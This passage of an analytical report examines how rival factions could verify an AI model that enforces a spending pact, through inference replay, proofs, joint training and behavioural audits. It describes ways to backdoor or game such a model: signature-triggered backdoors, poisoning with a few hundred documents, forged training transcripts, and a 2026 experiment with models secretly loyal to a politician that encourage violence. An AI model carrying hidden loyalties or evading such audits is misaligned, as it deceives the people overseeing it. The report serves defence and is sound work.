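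More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR was tested against a copy of the agreed model that stored its weights in only 4 bits each, a common way to save money. When a random 300-token batch from the copy was compared with one from the agreed model, the copy's batch looked more suspicious more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Activation-DiFR, another method from the same team, did equally well with only two tokens. It compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values and doesn't check how the tokens were chosen. Token-DiFR did worse when honest machines used different GPUs. For one Qwen model, the difference between two NVIDIA chips made it hard to detect a small increase in the randomness setting.

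Methods that check only the model's internal values can't show that the model wrote the text. *TOPLOC* records a fingerprint of these values, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and had no false alarms or misses in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest host can write any text it likes, run the genuine model over it and record genuine fingerprints. B could write "freeze C" by hand and pass the check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also reports that TOPLOC misses tampering that leaves the model's final values almost unchanged, such as small edits to the weights.

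Published detection rates mostly concern providers that cut costs. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for example, tests whether an audit can catch a provider that substitutes an 8-billion-weight model for a 70-billion one. B wants to change only one verdict, so it has no reason to replace the whole model, and a single altered word has little effect on an average over 300 tokens. The factions should therefore require an exact match on the words that decide the case. If honest replays disagree about those words, the model was close to undecided, and the enforcer shouldn't freeze anyone's money because of that verdict.

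The factions can also remove most of the rounding differences, which commercial providers find harder to do. They can buy identical GPUs, run identical software and process one case at a time, or they can use a model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, with exactly one permitted result for every rounding step. Solberg built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. In a test on Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions, but on MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 81.8 per cent against the original's 83.2. These losses seem modest in return for a verdict that C can reproduce bit for bit.

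### How many decisions to replay

If C replays a random 5 per cent of decisions, it has a 95 per cent chance of missing any particular one. If 60 decisions have been altered, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 per cent, so it catches at least one 95 per cent of the time. The chance of catching at least one falls to 40 per cent if 10 decisions have been altered, and to 5 per cent if only one has.

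| Share of decisions replayed | Chance of catching 1 altered decision | 10 altered decisions | 60 altered decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures hold only if a replay always detects an altered decision and the entries to check are chosen at random after the enforcer has committed to the log. If they were chosen earlier, B could alter only the entries that C wasn't going to check. If all three factions sample independently, together they cover about 14 per cent of the log, but C can't count on A and B to report what they find.

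Sampling suits rules that a cheater would have to break many times. Baker and colleagues consider partial re-running as a check on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months, where there would be many chances to catch a violation. But B could gain the whole reserve from one false verdict. At a 5 per cent risk of detection, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than 19 times the gain, and no faction has 19 times the reserve to forfeit.

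Every faction should therefore replay a decisive verdict before it takes effect, but need only check a sample of routine approvals. This fits easily into the signing procedure under the 3-of-4 rule. B and C each replay the case against A before they sign the freeze, while the bank holds all payments. If the target is C, its replay may show that the verdict is false, but A, B and a compromised enforcer still have the three signatures they need. To prevent a wrongful freeze, the bank would have to wait for C's objection and have some way to judge it.

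If the calculation is exact, that judgement takes little computation. Each side records a hash of its intermediate values after every step, and the two sides then search for the first step at which their hashes differ. In a calculation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and a referee then repeats only the disputed step. Solberg notes that such schemes require a deterministic calculation and at least one honest party that holds the weights. Without determinism, rounding differences would make two honest sides disagree almost at once.

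Like a hash or an attestation report, a replay can't show that the model is fair. If A trained the model to excuse A's overspending, every faction that replays the decision will get the same wrong answer.

### Checking without repeating the work

C may not be able to afford the GPUs. A random check can avoid most of the work, because most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables. Suppose a machine multiplies the list (4, 5) by a table with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The correct answer is (13, 19). The checker picks two random multipliers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the rows into (4, 7). Multiplying this by the list gives 4 × 4 + 7 × 5 = 51, and combining the two parts of the answer gives 13 + 2 × 19 = 51. If the machine had claimed (13, 20), the second figure would be 53. The check will almost certainly catch a wrong answer if the machine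 must answer before it learns the multipliers and they come from a large enough range.

Combining the rows takes as much work as the multiplication, so the checker needs to prepare in advance. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses public tables that anyone can compute and verify once for each model. A server does the multiplications, and the client checks them and does the remaining steps itself. A laptop could check Llama 4, a 400-billion-weight model that it couldn't run, at 7 to 15 tokens a second, with almost no extra work for the server. C could thus replay a verdict on a rented machine that it doesn't trust, but only if the model's weights are public.

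A cryptographic proof of inference lets C check a verdict without the weights. The prover first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations. Random checks like the one above reduce a claim about the output to claims about the layer before it, and so on back to the input. This leaves a few claims about the committed weights, which the prover proves by revealing a little more data. The random numbers come from hashing the prover's messages, so the prover can't choose them and anyone can check the finished proof later. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the data, so the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. The bank could demand such a proof with every freeze order.

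By late 2026, the largest model with published proofs of this kind was Llama 4 Maverick (unrelated to the Yale system called Maverick). The proofs come from FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on a processor with 24 threads. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

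Solberg's system, Sable, appeared in the same month. It handles smaller models but longer texts, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model. Solberg compares both systems with zkLLM, from 2024:

| System | Largest model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
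| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |

These times make the earlier estimate of almost 14 hours per verdict out of date. If the reserve needed 3,000 verdicts a quarter, each with about 4,000 tokens of rules, records and reasoning, Sable could prove them all on one GPU in about 77 hours. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents a proof, the proofs would cost about $190.

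FlashProve's limits matter more for an enforcer. Its window of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, which is too short for the pact's rules and a stack of invoices. By default, a proof covers only one generated token. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short passes as a complete one, so B could cut "C overspent, as clause 9 permits" to "C overspent". Sable's proofs cover the whole reply and the rule for when it must stop.

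Both systems prove inference on a whole-number version of the model. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the FlashProve version's top choice at every position. The factions can avoid this mismatch by making the whole-number model the official enforcer from the start. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary inference without changing it, but its main result is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and its argument that the proofs hide the weights is incomplete.

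The software could also be wrong. Anthropic used a proof-checking program to verify the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that the company doesn't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. If A supplied the prover, C would want to write its own verifier.

### Who may hold the weights

C's strongest possible check is to replay decisions on its own machines, since it then relies on no one else's. But if every faction has the weights, each can also practise against the enforcer. A could draft an invoice, run the model on it, and repeat with new wording thousands of times until the model excuses a forbidden payment, then file only that version. The log would show an ordinary invoice, and every honest replay would confirm the verdict.

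A copy of the weights might even let a guilty faction prevent a verdict. Solberg's whole-number model has no defined result if an intermediate value goes out of range, and the prover then has to stop. This didn't happen with 3.45 million tokens of real text or with 160 sequences built to cause trouble, but someone with the weights could search for an input that triggers it.

Hiding the weights doesn't solve the problem in the reserve, because A built the model and can't prove that it has deleted its copy, just as a faction can't prove that it has destroyed a key share. If B and C don't get the weights, only A can practise against the model or replay its verdicts on its own computers.

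The factions could keep the replay machine in a jointly guarded room and let it process only entries from the log, so that nobody can use it to experiment. Baker and colleagues list small computing clusters that rivals can secure together among the things that still need to be built. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they are discussing re-running the work of large data centres, and the reserve needs only a few GPUs. C would still have to rely on a machine that it can't take home, protected by the same seals and guards as the enforcer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a TEE instead of a guarded room to let a client replay a company's secret model, but with a TEE the factions would again have to trust the chip maker.

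Zero-knowledge proofs let C check each verdict on its own computer without seeing the weights, but they bring the slowdown and the short window. C also loses the chance to test the model privately, which it may need more than A needs secrecy. Infobae reports that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might still leak information about the weights, and Sable doesn't hide them at all. Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of them, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. At 3,000 verdicts a quarter, that would take about a year and a half.

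The factions could replace the model each quarter, before anyone has had long to practise against it or collect the leaked pieces. They would publish each retired model's weights, so that each faction could check them against the old hash and replay the whole quarter's decisions at home. This would give C its independent check, but up to three months late. Replays in the guarded room before each freeze would cover the delay, although C would depend on the room until then.

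Each replacement also has to be tested and signed, and C has less time to find a fault in each model. A trick that fools one version may work on the next if A has changed little between them. If A builds every version, A has a copy of each from its first day and a new chance every quarter to plant a bias.

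## Tracing how the model was trained

If A plants a backdoor in the enforcer before the factions first hash it, every check described so far will pass. C could search the finished weights for the backdoor. If that search can't succeed, C has to examine the model's provenance, meaning the record of the data, code and steps that produced it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. In the reserve, A could use such a key to adjust the pence on an invoice for a yacht so that the enforcer accepts it as famine relief.

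Their simplest construction works on any model and uses a digital signature. A adds a small circuit that runs beside the model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's answer with one that A chose. C could test the model on millions of invoices, but to find one that sets off the circuit it would have to forge A's signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography does. This construction doesn't hide the circuit, so someone who holds the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't trigger it.

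The second construction is hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer is a table of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. An honest trainer draws those numbers from a bell curve, while the malicious trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a faint regularity along one secret direction, and then trains honestly. Adding the secret direction to any input flips the sign of every value the first layer computes, which flips the answer. Detecting the regularity is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which newer encryption methods also rely. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a small pattern hidden in random data.

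C could therefore have proof that A ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, because A picked the random numbers.

### What the proofs do not cover

The second construction doesn't apply to the enforcer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction works only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model has no such distribution to compare against. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling the backdoored network from an honest one. But the construction still needs a frozen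 random first layer, and developers normally train every layer of a large language model, so this proof doesn't cover those models either.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the lattice-based version from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those made with the key, so the key gives A no advantage. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how it does so. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that far from practical, and in that scheme even an honest model would have to contain scrambled circuits.

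Nobody has proved that A can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from a rival who holds its weights. But the signature construction shows that C can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone, however many invoices it tries.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

C might be able to remove the backdoor's effects without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program should add numbers modulo 17 but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs, including 3 + 4. C picks a random number, say 9, and asks for 3 + 9 and 4 − 9, which both equal 12 modulo 17. It then asks for 12 + 12 and gets 7, the right answer, without asking for 3 + 4. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time, so C repeats the procedure with new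 random numbers and takes the most common result.

This works because C can break one sum into random sums and combine the answers. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows how to break "does this shipping bill count as famine relief?" into random questions in the same way. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach might work on real models.

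C could also try to train the backdoor away. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers as before but ordinary further training doesn't change it. C would notice that the model had stopped learning, though, and that would be a reason to reject it. Practical backdoors can be harder to deal with because the model goes on learning other things. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour sometimes hid it instead of removing it.

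### How little poisoned data is enough

A can also plant a backdoor without editing the weights directly, by slipping documents into the training data. According to Lamerton and Roger, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). The number hardly grew with model size, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching an enforcer to excuse one faction may take more examples.

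Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If 250 documents out of 100 million are poisoned and C reads 10,000 at random, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one, so it has to screen everything by machine. C can tolerate false alarms, because the factions can delete suspicious documents without proving that they are poisoned. If a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, they lose about 100,000 documents, only 0.1 per cent of the total. If the same filter catches nine-tenths of the poisoned documents, 25 are left, which is well below 250, though nobody has shown that 25 are harmless.

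It is unclear how well filters would work at this scale. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a language model screening the training data could still identify poisoned examples when they made up about 3 per cent of it, but less precisely than at higher rates. The poisoned share in the example above is more than ten thousand times smaller.

C can exploit a weakness of poisoning described in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The paper considers an attacker who can influence a model only by choosing which training inputs are labeled with the malicious response. If the model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples through ordinary training, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, so the attacker can't install it.

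Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. The hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret multiplier, added the results and used the remainder of the sum. On new lists, the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions did no better than chance, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

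The result assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger working, and C will have none until A uses it. In one of Kaneko's tests, the defender generated its own examples by searching the model for strings that produced the malicious response, and this worked unless the trigger combined nine or ten strings. But the response in that test was a fixed insult. In the reserve it would be an ordinary acquittal, which C couldn't tell from an honest verdict without already knowing the right one. Kaneko's argument also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the random numbers, edits the weights, or writes training texts fitted to a secret key. Draguns and colleagues used the second method in 2024 to build cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Joint training can prevent an attacker from controlling the random numbers or editing the weights.

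### Starting from a model that one faction made

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and A already has one. The factions could fine-tune A's model together, training it a little further on examples of the pact's rules. But A could have tampered with the model in any way while building it, and the factions would jointly inspect only the last and smallest stage of training.

A's preferences could also get in less obviously. Lamerton and Roger mention evidence that traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model made to favour owls wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although no list mentioned an animal. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from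 the same base model.

If the enforcer is derived from faction A's model, text written by A's other models could pass A's preferences to it, and a filter that looks for suspicious content would find nothing to remove. The factions should exclude text written by models related to the enforcer, but they would have to trust A to identify it. Training the enforcer from new random weights is better protection, since it would then have no related models.

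A public model from a fourth party is a compromise. If its maker published the weights before anyone thought of the pact, the maker had no reason to favour A, just as the designers of the 6502 processor had no reason to cheat warhead inspectors. But C still has to trust the maker, and A may have put poisoned documents on the web before the maker collected its data.

### Training the model together

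To leave nobody in sole control, the factions could work through these steps:

1. They agree on the recipe, meaning the training code, the design of the network and the settings, and hash it. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that checking a training run is much harder when the trainer supplies the expertise as well as the computers. If only A's engineers understand the recipe, C has to hire people who can question it.
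2. They collect the data, and each faction screens all of it with its own tools and strikes out what it distrusts. They need a limit on strikes, or A could remove every document about shipping fraud. They then hash the remaining documents in a Merkle tree, like the entries in the decision log.
3. They draw the random seeds by the same commit-and-reveal protocol that selects machines for inspection. The seeds fix the starting weights and the order of the documents, so drawing them jointly blocks the attack from 2022. The data must be final before anyone knows the seeds, because otherwise A could choose documents to suit them.
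4. One faction runs the training and regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and of the other numbers that the training program needs to continue. It publishes the hash of each checkpoint immediately.
5. When training ends, the factions draw random segments between neighbouring checkpoints. They load the first checkpoint of each segment in a data centre that they all accept, feed in the listed documents, and see whether they arrive at the next one.

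Storing the checkpoints is inconvenient. At twelve bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 840 gigabytes, and a thousand checkpoints take 840 terabytes.

The last step has the same weakness as replaying a sample of verdicts, because a trainer needs to falsify only one segment to swap the honest weights for others prepared elsewhere. The factions can improve their odds of catching the swap by also rerunning the segments in which the weights changed most, but a patient attacker would spread the change over many segments.

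Scher and Thiergart define a mutually trusted data centre as one that every party believes is secure enough not to leak the work it reruns. They list such centres among the things governments would need to start developing early, and suggest that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In the reserve, C's engineers could sit in the room while B's machines train the model. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done. A second full training run would show up on a meter, but a few hours of fine-tuning on one GPU probably wouldn't.

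The factions could avoid the shared data centre if each ran the whole training on its own machines, with the same seeds, and they compared hashes at every checkpoint. If the hashes differ, they can narrow the dispute to a single step, as they would for a disputed verdict. This requires the machines to produce identical results, to the last digit. Rounding differences matter more in training than in a verdict, because each step builds on the last and small differences grow.

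### Training transcripts and how to fake them

The checkpoints, the list of documents used at each step and the settings make up a training transcript. Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a trainer could use one as a "proof of learning", to show that it had done the work of training a model. A verifier reruns some of the steps and accepts the transcript if the results are close enough to the recorded ones. They assumed that faking a transcript would take at least as much work as honest training.

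Later work undermined that assumption. An attacker who has only the finished weights can invent earlier checkpoints, then adjust the listed data until each short step between them falls within the margin allowed for rounding. The attacker can also exploit a verifier that chooses predictably which steps to rerun. Baker and colleagues list how to detect data and code designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved research problem.

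More than one transcript may also fit the same weights. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022, with small image-recognition models, that a trainer can swap one batch of examples for another that moves the weights by almost the same amount. A could therefore train on one dataset and present a plausible transcript that lists another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a partial remedy in 2023. A model tends to fit recent training examples unusually well, so the verifier can test each checkpoint for traces of the data it had supposedly just processed. But a few hundred extra documents among millions would probably leave too faint a trace to detect.

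These attacks are most dangerous if A arrives with a finished model and a matching transcript, because A could have chosen the data, seeds and checkpoints afterwards. They are much weaker if the factions fix everything in advance, because with agreed data, jointly drawn seeds and exact arithmetic, the recipe has only one possible result. If C reruns the whole recipe and gets the same weights, the model is the one that honest training would have produced, whatever else A did in private. But if C has to allow a margin for rounding, A can hide changes within it.

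### A record made by the hardware

Instead of rerunning the training, the factions could check a record of it signed by a processor. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) call this property attestation in *PAL\*M*. The training program runs inside a protected virtual machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. It hashes the data, settings, network design and resulting weights, and the processor signs these hashes together with its measurement of the program. The signed report links the weights to the data and settings that produced them.

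Large datasets make this harder because they don't fit into protected memory. The program reads them from an ordinary disk, in random order, and B could change a document after the program hashes it but before the program uses it. To detect this, the team has the program hash each document at the moment of use and multiply the hashes together modulo a large prime. Suppose three documents have the hashes 3, 5 and 7. Their product modulo 17 is 3, whatever order the program reads them in. If B replaces the second document with one whose hash is 6, the product becomes 7. Each hash also covers the document's position in the dataset, so B can't substitute one document for another.

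The signed reports form a chain. One covers how raw text became training data, the next covers the training, and another can cover each answer. C could trace a freeze order back to the exact set of documents used to train the model that issued it.

In the tests, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights took almost seven hours to train on one GPU. The extra work took up 0.014 per cent of the total time when the data fitted into protected memory and 5.61 per cent when it didn't. For fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion weights, it took up at most 2.3 per cent. The share was higher for data preparation, at about 40 per cent, because preparing the data takes so little computation that hashing accounts for much of the time.

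Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, and their prototype assumes that the model's weights fit on a single GPU, so it can't handle a 140-gigabyte model. They also exclude physical attacks, so B could forge the reports with the 2025 memory-bus devices. The factions can't tell from the record whether the random numbers were chosen honestly unless they include their jointly drawn seeds in the settings that the program hashes.

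### What checking costs

Rerunning a segment takes about as much computation as training it did, so the total depends on how much the factions rerun. The Llama 3 run took about 21 million GPU-hours. Rerunning 5 per cent of it would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for 44 days, which is far more hardware than the factions need in the small guarded room where they replay verdicts. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. In the property attestation tests, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took about four and a half hours on one GPU, so every faction could rerun all of it overnight.

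| Way of checking the training | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every faction trains the model in full | Three times the cost of one run | Needs machines that agree to the last digit |
| Rerun a random 5% in a shared data centre | 5% of the training run | Misses a single false segment 95% of the time |
| Property attestation | Up to 5.6% of total time for GPT-2 | Physical attacks; one GPU only |
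| Cryptographic proof of training | About 15 minutes for one step of a small image network | Far too slow for a language model |

The last figure comes from a 2024 system that Chantasantitam and colleagues cite, and training a language model takes many thousands of much larger steps. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need. He gives 18 months to four years for research and another four years for wide use, a range taken from an estimate for controls built into chips. The reserve needs only a few machines, so it could skip most of the four years for wide use. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development.

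Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a base model, so the factions could jointly train one base model, check it as thoroughly as their resources allow, and fine-tune it into a new enforcer each quarter, with all three rerunning the fine-tuning in full. A would no longer build each replacement alone, but its tricks would carry over more easily between versions that share a base.

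## Testing the enforcer's behaviour

C can also give the enforcer cases to judge and look at its verdicts. If C has the weights, C can do this on its own computers, without help from A or B.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose C writes 10,000 cases to which it knows the right answers, and the enforcer gets them all right. The enforcer could still have a rare fault that the tests missed. But if it failed in 0.03 per cent or more of such cases, it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting all 10,000 right (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), so C can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. In general, if all n tests pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is close to p = 3/n when n is large. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

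At 3,000 verdicts a quarter, a rate of 0.03 per cent would mean almost one wrong verdict every quarter. To bring the bound down to one wrong verdict in ten years, C would need 360,000 clean cases. Somebody has to decide the right verdict in each case. At ten minutes a case, that would take one person about 1,700 hours for 10,000 cases and 60,000 hours for 360,000.

The bound also covers only cases like those C tested. If 9,900 of the 10,000 were routine purchases and 100 were real disputes, the bound for disputes is 3/100, or 3 per cent. Testing ten thousand versions of the same rice invoice would reveal little about how the enforcer handles shipping. If A has practised against the weights, the failure rate on ordinary invoices does not predict how the enforcer will handle the invoice A chooses to file.

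### Triggers that tests cannot reach

Suppose A has trained the enforcer to excuse any payment with a particular 12-character reference. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are about 4.7 billion billion possible references. If C tried a billion of them at random, it would have about a one in five billion chance of hitting the right one. C's statistical bound would be correct, since the enforcer would judge almost every possible invoice properly, but it wouldn't protect C, because A knows which reference to use.

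C might find a short trigger by studying the weights, but there are some triggers that a tester can't produce even when they know the rule. A computer can quickly multiply two primes with hundreds of digits each, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. A model could behave well unless its input contained the two factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. C would need those factors to write a test that sets off the bad behaviour.

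Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They point out that very long inputs cause a similar problem, because a record that builds up over years takes a lot of computation to simulate. With RSA-2048 itself, the bad behaviour would start only after somebody had factored the number. A could instead multiply two large primes of its own, keep them secret, and use the trigger whenever it liked. This resembles the signature-based backdoor from 2022.

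The essay suggests supervising the system whenever it meets an input that the testers could not have produced. The factions could also keep such inputs away from the model. If every payment had to be filed on a form with 200 approved suppliers, 50 purposes and 10 ranges of amounts, there would be only 100,000 possible forms, and C could test them all. If the arithmetic is exact, the enforcer would give the same answers later. But it could no longer read the invoices, which is what the factions wanted an AI model for, and if it also considered earlier payments, there would again be too many combinations to test. As a compromise, a small program that every faction has checked could delete reference numbers and other text irrelevant to the rules.

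### Sealed cases

If A sees C's cases in advance, it can train the model to pass them. If C can change its cases afterwards, it can claim that a verdict it dislikes was wrong all along. A sealed procedure prevents both:

1. Each faction privately writes its cases, with the verdict it expects and the clause that supports it. It adds a long random number to each case, so that nobody can identify the case by hashing guesses, and publishes a single hash for the whole set.
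2. The factions publish the hash of the finished model, its code and its instructions.
3. Each faction opens its cases, and the others check them against the hash.
4. Every faction runs all the cases on its own machine and compares the results.

If the factions hash the cases in a Merkle tree, C can open some now and keep the rest sealed. C will need the sealed cases for later tests, because once A has read a case, it can train next quarter's enforcer to get that case right without fixing the underlying fault.

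The factions will disagree about some of the expected verdicts. A might submit 3,000 cases in which the supposedly correct answer always favours A. A majority vote on the right answers would let A and B outvote C, and counting only unanimous cases would let A strike out any case that might expose A. It's simpler for each faction to test the enforcer on its own cases and refuse to sign if the enforcer fails them. Starting the enforcer already requires all three signatures, so this gives nobody a new veto. It's also better to discover a disagreement about the pact during testing than after a freeze.

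### Swapping the names

Faction C can test the enforcer for bias without knowing the right verdict. It writes a case in which faction A paid a shipping company, then makes a copy in which C made the same payment. If the pact treats the two factions alike, the verdicts should match.

Suppose C runs 1,000 such pairs and gets these results:

| | Enforcer excuses C | Enforcer freezes C |
|---|---|---|
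| **Enforcer excuses A** | 571 pairs | 29 pairs |
| **Enforcer freezes A** | 9 pairs | 391 pairs |

In 962 pairs the name made no difference. In the other 38, the enforcer was harsher on C 29 times and harsher on A 9 times. If the enforcer had no bias, each of these 38 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 29 or more going against C would be about 1 in 1,200. C has good evidence that the enforcer treats it more harshly because of its name.

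Without the pairing, C would probably miss this bias. Across the 1,000 cases, the enforcer froze A 400 times and C 420 times. If C had tested each name on a different set of 1,000 cases, a gap that small could easily have come from chance differences between the sets. The bias is small on average, about 20 extra freezes per 1,000 cases, but it affects the close cases, which are the ones the factions will fight about.

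In the closest published test, Anthropic checked whether its models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more. The test measured ordinary favouritism in models that nobody had deliberately trained to hide it.

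A model can also recognise a faction by things other than its name. A's invoices come from A's ports and suppliers, and may be in A's language. If only the names are swapped, a model that favours A's suppliers would treat both versions of a pair alike and pass. C can swap the suppliers and ports too, but some of the resulting records will look odd, which may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

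The factions could use the same idea as a permanent safeguard by having a small program replace their names with random labels before the model reads anything. The enforcer could then identify a faction only from other details. This doesn't help if the pact gives the factions different allowances, since the allowance would identify them.

### The 2026 audit of secret loyalties

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published an experiment close to C's problem. They modified versions of the language model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights so that each was secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model tended to encourage violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

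The loyalty worked about equally well at all three sizes. It appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1 per cent where the user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, without looking at the weights. They used five fixed techniques:

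- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer, such as the start of a confession, and letting it finish;
- doing the same in what looks like the model's private notepad;
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a piece of text about its loyalty;
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

Each technique had ten prompts, run three times each. The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. Each figure in the table is the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty.

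| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that sets off the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The favoured politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

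Even when the auditors knew exactly which kind of user would trigger the model's favouritism, they found nothing until they also knew whom it favoured. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing in 150 answers is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2 per cent, and those answers came from only 50 different prompts. Once the auditors had the name, direct questions worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 17 per cent.

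They also used Petri, an AI agent that makes up scenarios and holds conversations with the model under audit. It ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. At the full-knowledge level, people who read the transcripts found it in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. But the untouched 1.5-billion model, which had no secret loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, sometimes by helping an extremist who wanted help.

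The five fixed techniques gave no false alarms on untouched models, but only after people had checked the results by hand. An AI judge first flagged 106 answers across all the audited models, and 71 of them were real detections. Models under leading questions often invent hidden loyalties to go along with the questioner. Lamerton and Roger knew which loyalty they had installed, so they could reject any answer that didn't match it. C would have no description of the loyalty to compare answers against.

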